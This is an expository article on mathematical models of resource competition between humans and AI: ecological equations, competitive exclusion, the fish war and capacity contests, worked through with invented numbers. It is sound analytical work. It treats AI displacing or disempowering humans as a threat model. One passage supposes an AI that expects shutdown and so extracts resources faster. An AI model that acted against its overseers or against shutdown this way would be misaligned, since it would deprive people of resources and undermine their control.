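# Dynamical-systems and game-theory models of competition between humankind and AI for shared resources

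## What do these models describe, and what must each of them specify?

Models of human-AI resource competition are small systems of equations, or games, in which people and AI systems draw on the same electricity, chips, land or income. Ecologists, economists and theorists of war developed most of the methods long before anyone applied them to AI. The models are used to work out how the resources would be divided in the long run. Each side might settle at a steady share, one might end up with nearly everything, or the two together might use up what they depend on. A modeler must fix a number of assumptions about both sides before a model can predict any of these outcomes.

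In these models, a shared resource is something that humans and AI both use, and that one side's use can make scarcer for the other. Electric power is an example, because a power station whose full output goes to a data centre has none left for the town next to it. This definition excludes a published proof, since any number of readers can use it at once.

### From Butler's letter to formal models

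In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's recent theory to watches and steam engines. He argued that machines were improving faster than animals ever had and would in time become the superior race, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people might be quite comfortable under this arrangement, since it was reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly" while they needed people to feed, repair and build them. But machines would depend on people only until they developed "reproductive organs" of their own, and he saw that people had an interest in helping them do so. The letter ends rather abruptly with a call for war to the death against every machine.

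Butler therefore conjectured both that dependence brings kindness and that dependence may end. For more than a century, people explored this conjecture mostly in words. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with Butler's sentence and reaches a conditional answer to it. The paper traces the idea through Farmer and Belin, who in 1991 described early artificial life-forms as relying on humans to reproduce, a partnership that could give way to autonomous systems.

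Mathematical models of competition between humans and AI are recent. An undated forum essay, *From Conflict to Coexistence*, found "almost no formalized game-theoretic modeling" of humans facing artificial general intelligence (AI that can stand in for people across most kinds of work). The notable exception it cited was an article by Salib and Goldstein (2026) on giving AI systems legal rights. Goldstein (2025) applied a bargaining model of war to AI and humanity. *Serious Games* (2025) proposed the war of attrition, a contest in which two players hold out for a resource until one withdraws, as a possible starting point. Several fuller models followed in 2026, including *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, which treats humans and AI systems as two coupled sets of agents in one dynamical system.

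### A system that changes by rule

A dynamical system is a list of quantities, called state variables, and a rule for how each one changes. Three are enough here: the amount R of a resource, the size H of the human population and the size A of the AI population. Next year's R equals this year's R plus regrowth, minus what humans and AI systems take. H and A each rise or fall depending on how much of the resource they can get.

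For regrowth, a common choice is the logistic rule, which Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, set out in their review of models of fisheries, pastures and other stocks that many users share:

regrowth = r × R × (1 − R/K)

Here r is the growth rate when the stock is small, and K is the level the stock approaches if nobody harvests it. Regrowth is largest when the stock is half of K. If K is 100 units and r is 0.4 a year, that maximum is 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10 units a year.

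If both populations are fixed, with humans taking 5 units a year and AI systems 2.5, the stock has a steady state at R = 75. Regrowth there is 0.4 × 75 × 0.25 = 7.5, which equals the combined take, so the stock doesn't change from year to year. This steady state is stable because the stock returns to it after a small change. At 80 the stock regrows only 6.4 and falls, while at 70 it regrows 8.4 and rises. Regrowth is also 7.5 at R = 25, but that steady state is unstable. At 24 the stock regrows slightly less than the two sides take, so it falls, regrows even less, and runs out. All starting points above 25 lead to 75 and together form its basin of attraction. Under the same rules, a stock that starts below 25 runs out.

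If the AI side's take rises above 5, the combined take exceeds 10, which is more than the resource can regrow at any level. Both steady states then vanish, and the resource runs out from every starting point. Mathematicians call this threshold, where the possible outcomes change, a bifurcation.

So far the AI population has been constant. Now its take grows by 10 per cent after any year in which the stock was above 50 and shrinks by 10 per cent after any other year, while humans still take 5. Calculating year by year with these invented numbers gives the following results.

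| Year | Stock R | AI take | Combined take | Regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| 15 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| 22 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| 26 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 0 | – | – | – |

The AI side passes the threshold in year 8, when the stock still looks healthy. Its take shrinks every year from year 16 and has halved by year 22. This is too late, because even an immediate return to the original take of 7.5 would leave the stock at 20.7, below 25 and outside the basin. If the AI side starts to cut back at a stock of 70, the stock stays between 65 and 75 for all 27 years. The two versions differ only in when the state of the resource affects its use, not in how greedy either side is.

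In a coupled model, competitors change their environment and the changed environment affects them in turn, which is why modellers follow these systems through time. In Li and colleagues' fishery equations, harvests lower the stock, and a lower stock reduces what the same effort brings in later. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) gives a far larger example, the photosynthetic bacteria that filled the atmosphere with oxygen about two billion years ago. Its general equations therefore have one part for how the environment affects each species and another for how each species alters the environment. Humans and AI can also be coupled through data rather than a physical stock. AI systems learn from data that people produce, people change their behaviour in response to those systems, and the changed behaviour becomes the next round of data.

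### Players who choose

The populations in that example follow a rule, whereas game theory models players that weigh their options. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's objective is the quantity it is assumed to maximise. Describing an AI system as having an objective implies nothing about whether it has an inner life. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats a population's preferences as a summary of what its members reliably do.

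Suppose humans and AI each decide whether to draw on a resource lightly or heavily. In each cell below, the human payoff comes first.

| | AI side draws lightly | AI side draws heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Humans draw lightly | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans draw heavily | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI side draws lightly, humans get 3 by drawing lightly and 5 by drawing heavily. If the AI side draws heavily, humans get 0 by drawing lightly and 1 by drawing heavily. Drawing heavily gives humans the higher payoff in both cases, and the same holds for the AI side. Both therefore draw heavily and get 1, although both would have got 3 by drawing lightly. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. A game with this pattern of payoffs is called a prisoner's dilemma.

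Repeating the game can change the result. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next period relative to the present one. At 0.9, a unit next year counts as 0.9 now, and a unit the year after counts as 0.81. Suppose the two sides play this game every year forever, and each draws lightly until the other draws heavily, then draws heavily for good. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Drawing heavily brings 5 now and 1 every year after, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14, so restraint is better. At 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and drawing heavily about 5.4. Under the general condition in Li and colleagues' review, the dividing line here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

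Patience helps only when a player can retaliate in a later round. Salib and Goldstein use payoffs in the same proportions (1,000, 3,000 and 5,000) for a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack in their game aims to disempower the opponent permanently. A disempowered victim cannot retaliate, so the arithmetic of the last paragraph does not apply.

The payoff table above stays the same every year however heavily the two sides draw on the resource, which is unrealistic if the resource can run out. In a dynamic game, the players' choices change R, and the new R changes what they can gain next time. A farsighted agent, with a discount factor near 1, takes all those later effects into account when it chooses.

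### Five choices

A model of this kind must specify who the players are, what resources they share, how those resources renew, what each player wants, and how far ahead each player looks.

An AI population, unlike a human one, has no natural unit to count. Mohseni treats all the AI systems in use at a given time, including copies and variants, as one party. Lo and Zhao count fixed quantities of computing power, so a larger population means more hardware in use rather than more products on sale. If a firm replaces thousands of small systems with one large one, the number of systems falls, but the computing power in use can rise.

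A model can include one shared resource or several. Mohseni combines all resources into a single unit, of which humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. This keeps the algebra short but requires assuming that power, land and chips can substitute for each other. Ecological models usually keep resources separate, because two consumers that need somewhat different things compete less.

The model families differ in how the resource renews. In the worked example, the stock regrows logistically from what the users leave, as a forest does, and *Les Houches lectures on Theoretical Ecology* (2025) gives the same form as the typical supply rule. Sunlight arrives at a rate that does not depend on how much was used before. The single unit in Mohseni's model does not renew, so the only question is how to divide it.

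Modellers express much of what they assume about each side's wants in the shape of its payoff curve. In Mohseni's calculations the human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s measures how productive those resources are in human hands. This payoff rises quickly and then flattens, so with s = 1, people with half the resources get about 62 per cent of the payoff they would get from all of them. The goal output of an AI that no longer needs humans rises in a straight line, so half the resources give it half the output. By choosing these formulas, the modeller assumes that humans can come close to having enough while the AI keeps gaining at the same rate from more resources.

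Some models include no foresight. In ecological models, populations grow when they have enough resources and shrink when they do not. Evolutionary models include AI lineages, which are groups of AI instances that share an inherited policy, such as the copies of one AI model family. The lineage that multiplies fastest over the long run becomes common without any planning.

| Family | Players | What they share | How it renews | What each side wants | How far each looks ahead |
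|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Two populations | Resources that limit growth | Regrowth or steady inflow | Nothing; numbers follow supply | Not at all |
| Dynamic game | Two decision-makers | A stock both draw down | Regrowth of what they leave | The largest discounted sum of benefits | As far as the discount factor reaches |
| Conflict and bargaining | Two parties that can fight or settle | A pie that fighting may shrink | Usually not at all | A bigger share, or more of its goal | One deal, or later deals after power shifts |
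| Economic | Workers, owners, firms and AI systems | Income, land, computing | Production and investment | Consumption or profit | One period up to an endless horizon |
| Evolutionary | AI lineages and a human population | Computing, capital, human support | With each round of deployment | Nothing; selection favours long-run growth | Not at all |

Each row in the table is a pure type, but actual models mix them. Mohseni's is mostly a bargaining model, then becomes evolutionary when AI variants that keep more for themselves start to spread.

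All five families tend to treat "humankind" and "AI" as if each were one thing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their two players are a simplification, borrowed from models that treat whole nations as single actors. They add that this may be less of a simplification for AI than it looks, since millions of copies with identical goals and the ability to coordinate would act much like one decision-maker. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) instead describes AI agents that differ widely and may act for competing companies or interest groups.

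## What happens if both populations simply grow on one resource?

Ecologists have long studied pairs of populations that make no plans. Treating humans and AI this way is a useful starting point because it leaves out strategy, deception and war. If one side dies out even in this model, its extinction doesn't require hostility from the other.

### Lotka-Volterra competition

The oldest model of this kind goes back to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra in the 1920s. Applied to humans and AI, it reads:

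dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − (H + αA)/K_H)

dA/dt = r_A × A × (1 − (A + βH)/K_A)

Here dH/dt is the rate at which the human population H changes, and dA/dt is the same for the AI population A. With no AI present, the first equation is the logistic rule again, and humans level off at K_H. α measures how much one unit of AI crowds humans, compared with one extra unit of humans, and β likewise measures how much one unit of humans crowds AI. Both are positive when the populations compete, and would be negative if they helped each other.

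The long-run outcome depends on whether a tiny population of each kind can grow when the other already fills the world. Humans can if K_H is larger than αK_A, and AI can if K_A is larger than βK_H. The table applies both tests with the invented values K_H = 100 and K_A = 150.

| α | β | Can humans grow among AI? | Can AI grow among humans? | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes (100 > 75) | Yes (150 > 50) | Both persist, at H = 33 and A = 133 |
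| 1 | 0.5 | No (100 < 150) | Yes (150 > 50) | Only AI persists |
| 0.5 | 2 | Yes (100 > 75) | No (150 < 200) | Only humans persist |
| 1 | 2 | No (100 < 150) | No (150 < 200) | One persists, depending on the start |

Neuhauser and Pacala, in *An explicitly spatial version of the Lotka–Volterra model with interspecific competition*, call the outcome in the last row "founder control" because the population that establishes itself first can keep the other out.

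The growth rates r_H and r_A appear in neither test. According to lecture slides from West Virginia University, growth rates and starting numbers do not affect which population survives, except under founder control. So in this model, AI multiplying much faster than people is not by itself evidence that it would displace them.

The outcome depends instead on the coefficients, which reflect the resources each population uses. According to *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021), if one population uses only a subset of the other's resources, its equation has a coefficient of at least 1, and the other's has a coefficient below 1. An AI population that needs only electricity would use a subset of what people need, so the coefficients would favour humans. They would favour AI if it could turn everything people live on, including farmland, into computing.

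α and β are difficult to estimate directly because each combines many factors into one number. Cui and colleagues instead derive them from the underlying resources. For resources that regrow logistically, they find that competition strengthens as one species depletes more of what the other needs, and weakens as the resource renews faster. For resources supplied from outside, the coefficients depend on which population is already present, so no single pair of values describes the whole contest. Electricity is closer to this second case, so it is safer to include the resource in the equations.

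### Naming the resource

A consumer-resource model follows the resource as a state variable of its own. Here is a small one, a simplified form of the model Cui and colleagues use for resources supplied from outside:

dR/dt = S − R(H + A)

dH/dt = H(R − 0.2)

dA/dt = A(2R − 0.3)

The resource arrives at a constant rate S, and each unit of either population takes an amount R per unit of time. R therefore settles quickly near S/(H + A), the supply divided by the total population. In this example, whose numbers are invented, a human unit turns each unit of resource into one unit of growth and loses 0.2 to upkeep and death. An AI unit gets twice as much growth from the same resource but loses 0.3.

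Each population has a break-even level of R, at which it neither grows nor shrinks. For humans, R − 0.2 = 0 gives 0.20, and for AI, 2R − 0.3 = 0 gives 0.15. AI needs more to maintain itself, but it breaks even at a lower level because it gets twice as much growth from each unit of the resource. Again, the speed of growth doesn't affect the break-even level. If the AI equation were A(R − 0.15), AI would grow and shrink half as fast but still break even at 0.15.

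Let S = 1. Humans alone grow until R falls to 0.20, which happens at H = 1/0.20 = 5. A small AI population introduced at this point grows at 2 × 0.20 − 0.3 = 0.10, or 10 per cent per unit of time. It keeps growing until R reaches 0.15, where humans shrink by 5 per cent per unit of time. A numerical run starting with 0.1 units of AI gives the following path.

| Time | R | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
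| 0 | 0.200 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.189 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.166 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 75 | 0.155 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.151 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

The AI population approaches 1/0.15, or about 6.7 units, and the human population approaches zero. Humans decline because so many users now share the supply that each gets less than a human unit needs, even though AI never attacks anyone or takes more per unit than humans do.

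This result doesn't depend on the starting numbers. H grows at the rate R − 0.2, so H² grows at twice that rate, 2R − 0.4, while A grows at 2R − 0.3. The ratio H²/A therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, whatever the value of R. A constant supply can support only a limited amount of AI, so H has to go to zero.

Humans could reverse the outcome by lowering their break-even level below 0.15. They would need to increase their growth per unit of resource by more than a third, or cut their upkeep from 0.20 to below 0.15.

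### Competitive exclusion and its conditions

This is competitive exclusion, in which two populations limited by the same single resource cannot both persist unless they are exactly matched. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) credits the mathematics to Volterra and states his 1928 condition for a tie, which is that both species have the same ratio of hunting rate to death rate. In the model above, the corresponding ratios are 1/0.2 = 5 for humans and 2/0.3 = 6.7 for AI.

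In the best-known experiment, from 1934, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. The American ecologist David Tilman later used the break-even level to predict which species wins when a single resource is limiting. The winner is the species that can survive at the lowest level of that resource. *Geometry of ecological coexistence and niche differentiation* (2023) summarises his principle for several resources: every surviving species must be best at using a different one.

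The same logic applies between AI systems. A new AI lineage that can break even at R = 0.12 would displace the one that needs 0.15, and any remaining human population would then shrink by 8 per cent per unit of time instead of 5. Langley's "Singleton Attractor" (2026), an unreviewed student paper, applies competitive exclusion to rival AI systems in this way. The assumptions are strong, since real AI systems differ in their customers, owners and hardware, and any of these differences could give a weaker system its own niche.

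*The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments* (Hening and Nguyen, 2018) lists the strong assumptions that mathematicians usually require for competitive exclusion. The species must affect each other only through the resources. Growth must increase linearly with the resource, although this condition is unnecessary when there is only one resource. The resource must eventually run short as the populations grow, and it must be uniform in quality and across space. Members of a species must be treated as identical, and conditions must not change over time, whether on a schedule or at random. For most of these assumptions, a violation can let competitors coexist. For example, two herbivores can share one plant by eating different parts of it.

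Random variation has less predictable effects. Hening and Nguyen prove that random shocks to growth (white noise) do not let both species persist when growth is linear in the resource. The shocks can change which species survives, however, because long-run growth equals average growth minus half its variance. In the model above, AI introduced into a human population grows at an average rate of 0.10. If shocks gave that growth a variance above 0.20 per unit of time while human growth stayed steady, AI would die out instead of humans. Hening and Nguyen also show that random switching between a few environments can let both species persist, even when the same species has the advantage in every environment.

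Chance also matters in small populations. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022) reports simulations that had identical settings but different random seeds. Some ended in exclusion within one season, while in others both species lasted for more than a million generations. A correct theorem about the long run can therefore be of little use for predicting the next century.

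### Does it help if AI enlarges the supply?

AI might also increase the supply of the resource it consumes, for example by designing better solar cells or running power stations more efficiently. To test the effect of this, let each unit of AI add an amount g to the supply, which becomes S + gA. The rest of the model stays the same.

In the first case, g = 0.10, AI keeps growing until R is back at AI's break-even level of 0.15. At that point supply must equal use, so 1 + 0.10A = 0.15A and A = 20. Total supply is now 3, three times what humans had to themselves, but all of the extra supply supports AI, and humans still shrink by 5 per cent per unit of time.

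The result depends on how g compares with the two break-even levels, 0.15 for AI and 0.20 for humans. When g is below 0.15, AI ends up adding less than it takes and holds R at 0.15. When g is exactly 0.15, the AI population grows without limit, but R still tends to 0.15. When g is above 0.15, R tends to g, because almost all the supply comes from AI and almost all the users are AI. Humans gain only if g exceeds 0.20, so that each unit of AI adds more than a human unit needs to break even.

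| g | R in the long run | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | Settles at 6.7 | Shrink by 5% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | Settles at 20 | Shrink by 5% |
| 0.18 | 0.18 | Grows by 6% | Shrink by 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Grows by 20% | Grow by 5% |

The percentages are rates per unit of time. In the last row, humans do well in absolute terms, but their share of the total keeps falling because AI grows four times as fast.

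That last row also depends on supply growing forever. If supply stops growing because suitable land or sunlight runs out, the amount of AI has a ceiling too. But H²/A keeps shrinking at the same rate, because the earlier calculation did not depend on the size of the supply. Humans in this model therefore eventually decline to zero, though possibly after a long period of growth.

In this arrangement, AI adds to the supply and humans give nothing in return. Models in which each side raises the other's growth can behave quite differently.

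### A reserve, or a second resource

Humans do much better if AI cannot reach part of the supply. If a tenth of the supply is reserved for humans, and they can also draw on the open nine-tenths, human growth becomes H(Q + R − 0.2), where Q is what each human unit gets from the reserve. The AI equation stays the same.

AI still pushes R down to 0.15, so each unit of humans needs another 0.05 from the reserve. A reserve of 0.1 therefore supports 2 units of humans (H = 2). The open supply of 0.9 supports 0.9/0.15 = 6 units of humans and AI combined, so there are 4 units of AI. This steady state is stable, and each population can grow back after falling to very low numbers. Humans have dropped from 5 units to 2, but they persist indefinitely. They use 0.4 of the total supply, four times what the reserve provides.

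If the reserve is at least a quarter of the supply, AI cannot establish itself, because humans living partly on the reserve are numerous enough to hold the open resource at or below 0.15. If humans may use only the reserve, they still persist, but a reserve of a tenth of the supply supports just half a unit of them.

A second resource that AI has no use for works in the same way, but only if it can replace the first. Cui and colleagues distinguish substitutable resources from essential ones, such as carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, all of which a plant needs. If people need both food and electric power, and the scarcer of the two limits them, the human population still shrinks by at least 5 per cent while AI holds electric power at 0.15, however plentiful food is.

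People and AI might also coexist by occupying different places. *The Limits to AIs*, a blog essay Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, applies Gause's law to their competition for land, which people farm and AI would cover with solar panels. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people, and he compares its edge to the treeline, above which grass no longer has to compete with trees. He admits that AI could still cover this land with panels, at a lower yield. His case for coexistence therefore relies on AI moving into outer space, where sunlight is stronger and uninterrupted, but he does not model when the move would be worthwhile.

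The human reserve has to be enforced, unlike a treeline, which holds because trees cannot live above it. In the equations, AI never draws on the reserve, but nothing in them explains why AI, or the companies that run it, would respect that limit.

### How far the ecological analogy holds

Researchers have used these equations outside biology. *Species competition* (2008), for example, mentions technologies competing for a market. Electricity and chips can be treated as the shared resources in the basic model.

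Even within ecology, the equations rest partly on analogy. Hosni and Vulpiani (2018), in *Data science and the art of modelling*, describe how Volterra arrived at his related predator-prey equations by treating encounters between fish like collisions between gas molecules. Ecology has no counterpart to Newton's laws from which to derive the equations, but ecologists can at least test them on plankton in a tank.

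*A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) tried such equations on artificial agents. It simulated predators and prey with up to a million agents, each of which learned from experience how to serve its own interests. Predators that caught no prey starved, and both populations produced offspring. Their numbers rose and fell in a pattern similar to the predator-prey equations, which suggests that a population of clever individuals can still follow simple rules. But the researchers built breeding and starvation into the simulation, so it doesn't show whether real AI systems multiply in any comparable way.

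At present, humans and AI don't simply grow on one resource. In the model, AI multiplies whenever R is above 0.15, but in practice a company adds computing capacity when it expects customers to pay for it and can raise the money to build it. Spare electricity alone doesn't make AI grow, and investors can fund data centres faster than any biological growth rule would allow. Much of the money also comes, directly or indirectly, from people, so a shrinking human population would slow AI's growth by reducing the number of customers. The equations omit this link, which would weaken if firms run by AI came to sell mainly to one another. Bardi similarly notes that people still decide which AI systems get copied, though he thinks their role is shrinking.

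The human equation fits even less well. Microbes multiply when sugar is plentiful, but people in the countries that use the most energy per head tend to have the fewest children. A fall in R from 0.20 to 0.15 would not remove 5 per cent of humanity in each period. A more reasonable reading of H is the amount of human activity that the resource supports, such as heated homes, farms and factories. Extinction in the model would then mean that AI users had crowded people out of the market for power, which is a different and slower kind of harm.

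People and AI also affect each other directly, which violates Hening and Nguyen's condition that competitors interact only through the resources. Governments can ration electricity or limit construction, and owners can switch systems off. Figures for electricity use also record how much each side takes, but not its break-even level, the level at which it would begin to shrink. The model's numbers therefore can't be applied to the real world. Its more general finding, that a larger total supply can leave the less efficient user no better off, requires only that one side keeps expanding at a level of supply per user too low to sustain the other.

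## Does looking far ahead make the players preserve the resource?

The populations in the last section grow until the resource can support no more of them, because their equations include no foresight. A player that looks ahead has a reason to take less now, since what it leaves can regrow. The strength of that reason depends largely on who will get to use what it leaves.

Economists study this question with dynamic games, including differential games, which are set in continuous time. The resource can be almost anything that several parties draw down. Haider (2013), in *Rational utilisation of a common resource by multiple agents*, mentions oil, forests and the climate, as well as a 1973 model by Lancaster in which the players are a company's owners and workforce and the shared stock is its assets.

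### The fish war

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, built the standard example with international disputes over fishing rights in mind. Each period begins with a stock x. The two players take c1 and c2, and the rest grows into the next period's stock:

next x = (x − c1 − c2)^a

The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. From here on, a = 0.5, so the next stock is the square root of what the players leave. If they leave 0.25, the next stock is 0.5. A stock that nobody harvests settles at 1.

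Each player tries to maximize the discounted sum of the logarithms of its own consumption, with discount factor b1 for player 1 and b2 for player 2. The logarithm makes doubling consumption worth the same to a poor player as to a rich one, and makes consuming nothing infinitely bad.

Levhari and Mirman take three steps to find a Markov-perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player's action depends only on the current stock, not on the other's past behavior, and is the player's best choice at every stock level.

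First, suppose both players always take fixed fractions of the stock. If today's stock is 1 per cent larger, player 1 consumes 1 per cent more today, about *a* per cent more next period, *a*² per cent more in the period after, and so on. With discounting, each one-unit increase in log *x* is therefore worth 1 + *ab*1 + (*ab*1)² + … = 1/(1 − *ab*1) to player 1.

Second, player 1 chooses c1 to make the following as large as possible:

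log c1 + [ab1/(1 − ab1)] × log(x − c1 − c2)

The first term is the benefit of consuming now and the second is the value of what remains. At the best choice, a little more consumption adds exactly as much to the first term as it takes from the second, which gives

c1 = (1/(ab1) − 1) × (x − c1 − c2)

Third, player 2 reasons in the same way with b2. The stock is the sum of c1, c2 and the remainder, so it equals the remainder multiplied by 1/(ab1) + 1/(ab2) − 1. The fraction left is therefore

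fraction left = 1/(1/(ab1) + 1/(ab2) − 1)

Both players do take fixed fractions, as the first step supposed, so the solution is consistent.

With both discount factors at 0.95, ab is 0.475. The players leave 1/3.21, or 31 per cent, of the resource, and each takes 34 per cent. A joint planner choosing for both would leave the fraction ab, or 47.5 per cent, and give each player 26 per cent. The formulas for equal players in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) give the same figures.

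The rivals take larger fractions of the stock but consume less in the long run. At a = 0.5 the stock settles at a level equal to the fraction left, which is 0.31 under rivalry and 0.475 under the planner. Each player then consumes 0.107 per period under rivalry and 0.125 under the planner.

### Why patience is not enough

If one player leaves a little more of the resource than usual, the extra stock grows, and the other player takes 34 per cent of it in the next period. The first player still benefits from restraint, but the gain is a third smaller than it would be for a sole owner.

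More patience doesn't remove this loss. As both discount factors approach 1, the rivals leave a third of the stock, while the planner leaves half. Two rivals with discount factors of 0.95 leave as much as a sole owner with a discount factor of 0.62 would, so someone who observed only the harvest could easily mistake them for one impatient owner.

The number of players also matters. If ten equally patient players share the stock instead of two, they leave only 8 per cent of it. Competing AI companies would each have less reason to conserve the stock than a single AI player would, which is one reason to be careful with models that treat AI as a single player.

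At least the stock in these examples survives. That is a consequence of the growth rule, under which a nearly exhausted stock rebounds at an enormous rate. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows by a constant percentage however small it is. Suppose it grows by 8 per cent per period and both discount factors are 0.95. Their consumption rules then have a joint planner taking 5 per cent of the stock in each period and two rivals taking 9.5 per cent between them. The stock grows by 2.6 per cent per period under the planner and shrinks by 2.3 per cent under the rivals, until almost nothing is left. (The paper attaches the two growth factors to the wrong cases, and these figures follow from its consumption rules.)

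In this version, patience can preserve the stock. With discount factors of 0.97, the rivals take less and the stock grows. But if the stock grew by only 4 per cent per period, even the joint planner with a discount factor of 0.95 would run it down. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that even a sole owner may find it best to sell off the whole resource and invest the money if it could earn a higher return elsewhere.

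### An impatient side and a patient side

Suppose instead that the players differ, and humans have a discount factor of 0.5 while AI has one of 0.99. These numbers are invented, and a real AI system need not be patient. With a = 0.5, the formula gives the share of the stock left each period as 1/(4 + 2.02 − 1), or about 20 per cent. Humans take about 60 per cent and AI takes about 20 per cent.

| Discount factor, humans | Discount factor, AI | Humans take | AI takes | Left | Long-run consumption, humans | Long-run consumption, AI |
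|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.119 | 0.040 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 34% | 34% | 33% | 0.110 | 0.110 |

The first two rows show that when AI becomes patient, it consumes 23 percentage points less of the stock. Humans take 17 of those points, and fewer than 6 stay in the stock. This is because in equilibrium each player consumes the fraction 1 − ab of whatever the other leaves, which for humans is 75 per cent.

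The last two rows are more surprising. When the AI is patient, humans consume slightly more in the long run if they are impatient (0.119) than if they are patient too (0.110). Their impatience works like a threat, because the AI adjusts to the fact that they will take most of whatever it doesn't use. But the combined long-run consumption of the two sides is lower, at 0.16 instead of 0.22.

So in the fish war, a farsighted AI benefits humans, even shortsighted ones. This result doesn't support a general conclusion, because players in the fish war can provide for the future only by leaving the resource unharvested.

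### When the resource can build capacity

In a different two-period game, each side starts with one unit of its own. It can consume the unit now or turn part of it, k, into capacity, such as chips, factories or weapons. In the second period the two sides share a prize V = 2 in proportion to their capacities. Each side's total payoff is

(1 − k) + b × V × (own k)/(both k's added together)

Each side's best choice is the capacity at which a small increase would add as much to its discounted prize as it would take from its consumption. Dividing one side's condition by the other's shows that the ratio of their capacities equals the ratio of their discount factors. With discount factors of 0.99 for AI and 0.5 for humankind, AI's share of the prize is 0.99/(0.5 + 0.99), or 66 per cent.

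In the first period, humans put 0.22 into capacity and consume 0.78, while AI puts in 0.44 and consumes 0.56. In the second period, humans receive 0.67 and AI receives 1.33.

The shape of the payoff curve does not explain why this game's results differ from those of the fish war. Payoffs here are linear in consumption, while the fish war's are logarithmic. With logarithmic payoffs in both periods, AI still builds more capacity than humans (0.30 against 0.22) and wins 57 per cent of the prize. Changing the curve affects only the size of AI's lead.

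The contrast also holds for other discount factors. In the fish war, AI's fraction of the stock is

(1/(ab2) − 1)/(1/(ab1) + 1/(ab2) − 1)

which falls whenever b2, the AI side's discount factor, rises. In the contest its share is b2/(b1 + b2), which rises whenever b2 rises. A patient player consumes less today in both games. What it saves in the fish war stays in the common stock, where the other side can take it, and what it saves in the contest becomes capacity that only it controls. Patience therefore produces restraint when the resource is for consumption and must be left alone to grow, and accumulation when the resource can be turned into a claim on future resources.

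Electric power can serve either purpose. A household consumes it by heating rooms, while a data centre can use it to earn money for more data centres or to design better chips. If both sides had to draw the power for their capacity from one shared supply, the patient AI in this example would draw twice as much for that purpose as humans would.

Mutual patience also has opposite effects in the fishery and the contest. Two sides with discount factors of 0.99 preserve more of the fish stock than two with 0.5. In the contest, the more patient sides each build 0.495 of capacity instead of 0.25, still split the prize equally, and together spend almost half its value competing for it.

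A patient player may also behave impatiently if it expects to lose access. Suppose an AI system has a discount factor of 0.99 and estimates a 30 per cent chance in each period of being shut down for good. If it does not care what happens to the stock after a shutdown, it values a payoff in the next period at 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69, times the same payoff now. In *Benefits of Rent Sharing in Dynamic Resource Games*, van der Ploeg finds a related effect among political factions. When a rival threatens the faction in power, extraction is more voracious if the two do not share the proceeds equally.

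### Binding plans

The fish war's players see the stock in each period and adjust their catch to it. Under what economists call an open-loop plan, both must instead announce at the start how much they will take in every future period, and they can never revise those amounts. One might expect the players to do worse without new information.

Amir and Nannerup show that players with open-loop plans do better. Two equal players with such plans leave 47.5 per cent of the stock, exactly as the joint planner would, because each player treats the other's catches as fixed. If one player leaves an extra unit, the other cannot respond by taking a third of what grows from it, so the player that left the unit gets the whole return.

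*Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* shows that, in a class of continuous-time games, players who react to the stock behave like players with binding plans and a different discount rate. In its game of resource depletion, players with binding plans conserve more than those who react to the stock.

Amir and Nannerup accept that few real players would bind themselves forever, but they suggest that a regulator could make them do so. Each user would submit a schedule of future use, and the regulator would penalise departures from it. The regulator would mainly have to watch for several users departing together, because no user could gain by departing alone, whereas under quotas each user often gains by exceeding its quota.

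The proposal requires that the players affect each other only through the stock and that the stock's growth be certain, conditions that electricity and chips don't meet. If both sides bought power in one market, each would also raise the price the other paid. In Haider's model, the stock and the players' technology enter the payoffs directly, and players with open-loop plans still extract too fast. Both gain from agreeing to extract jointly.

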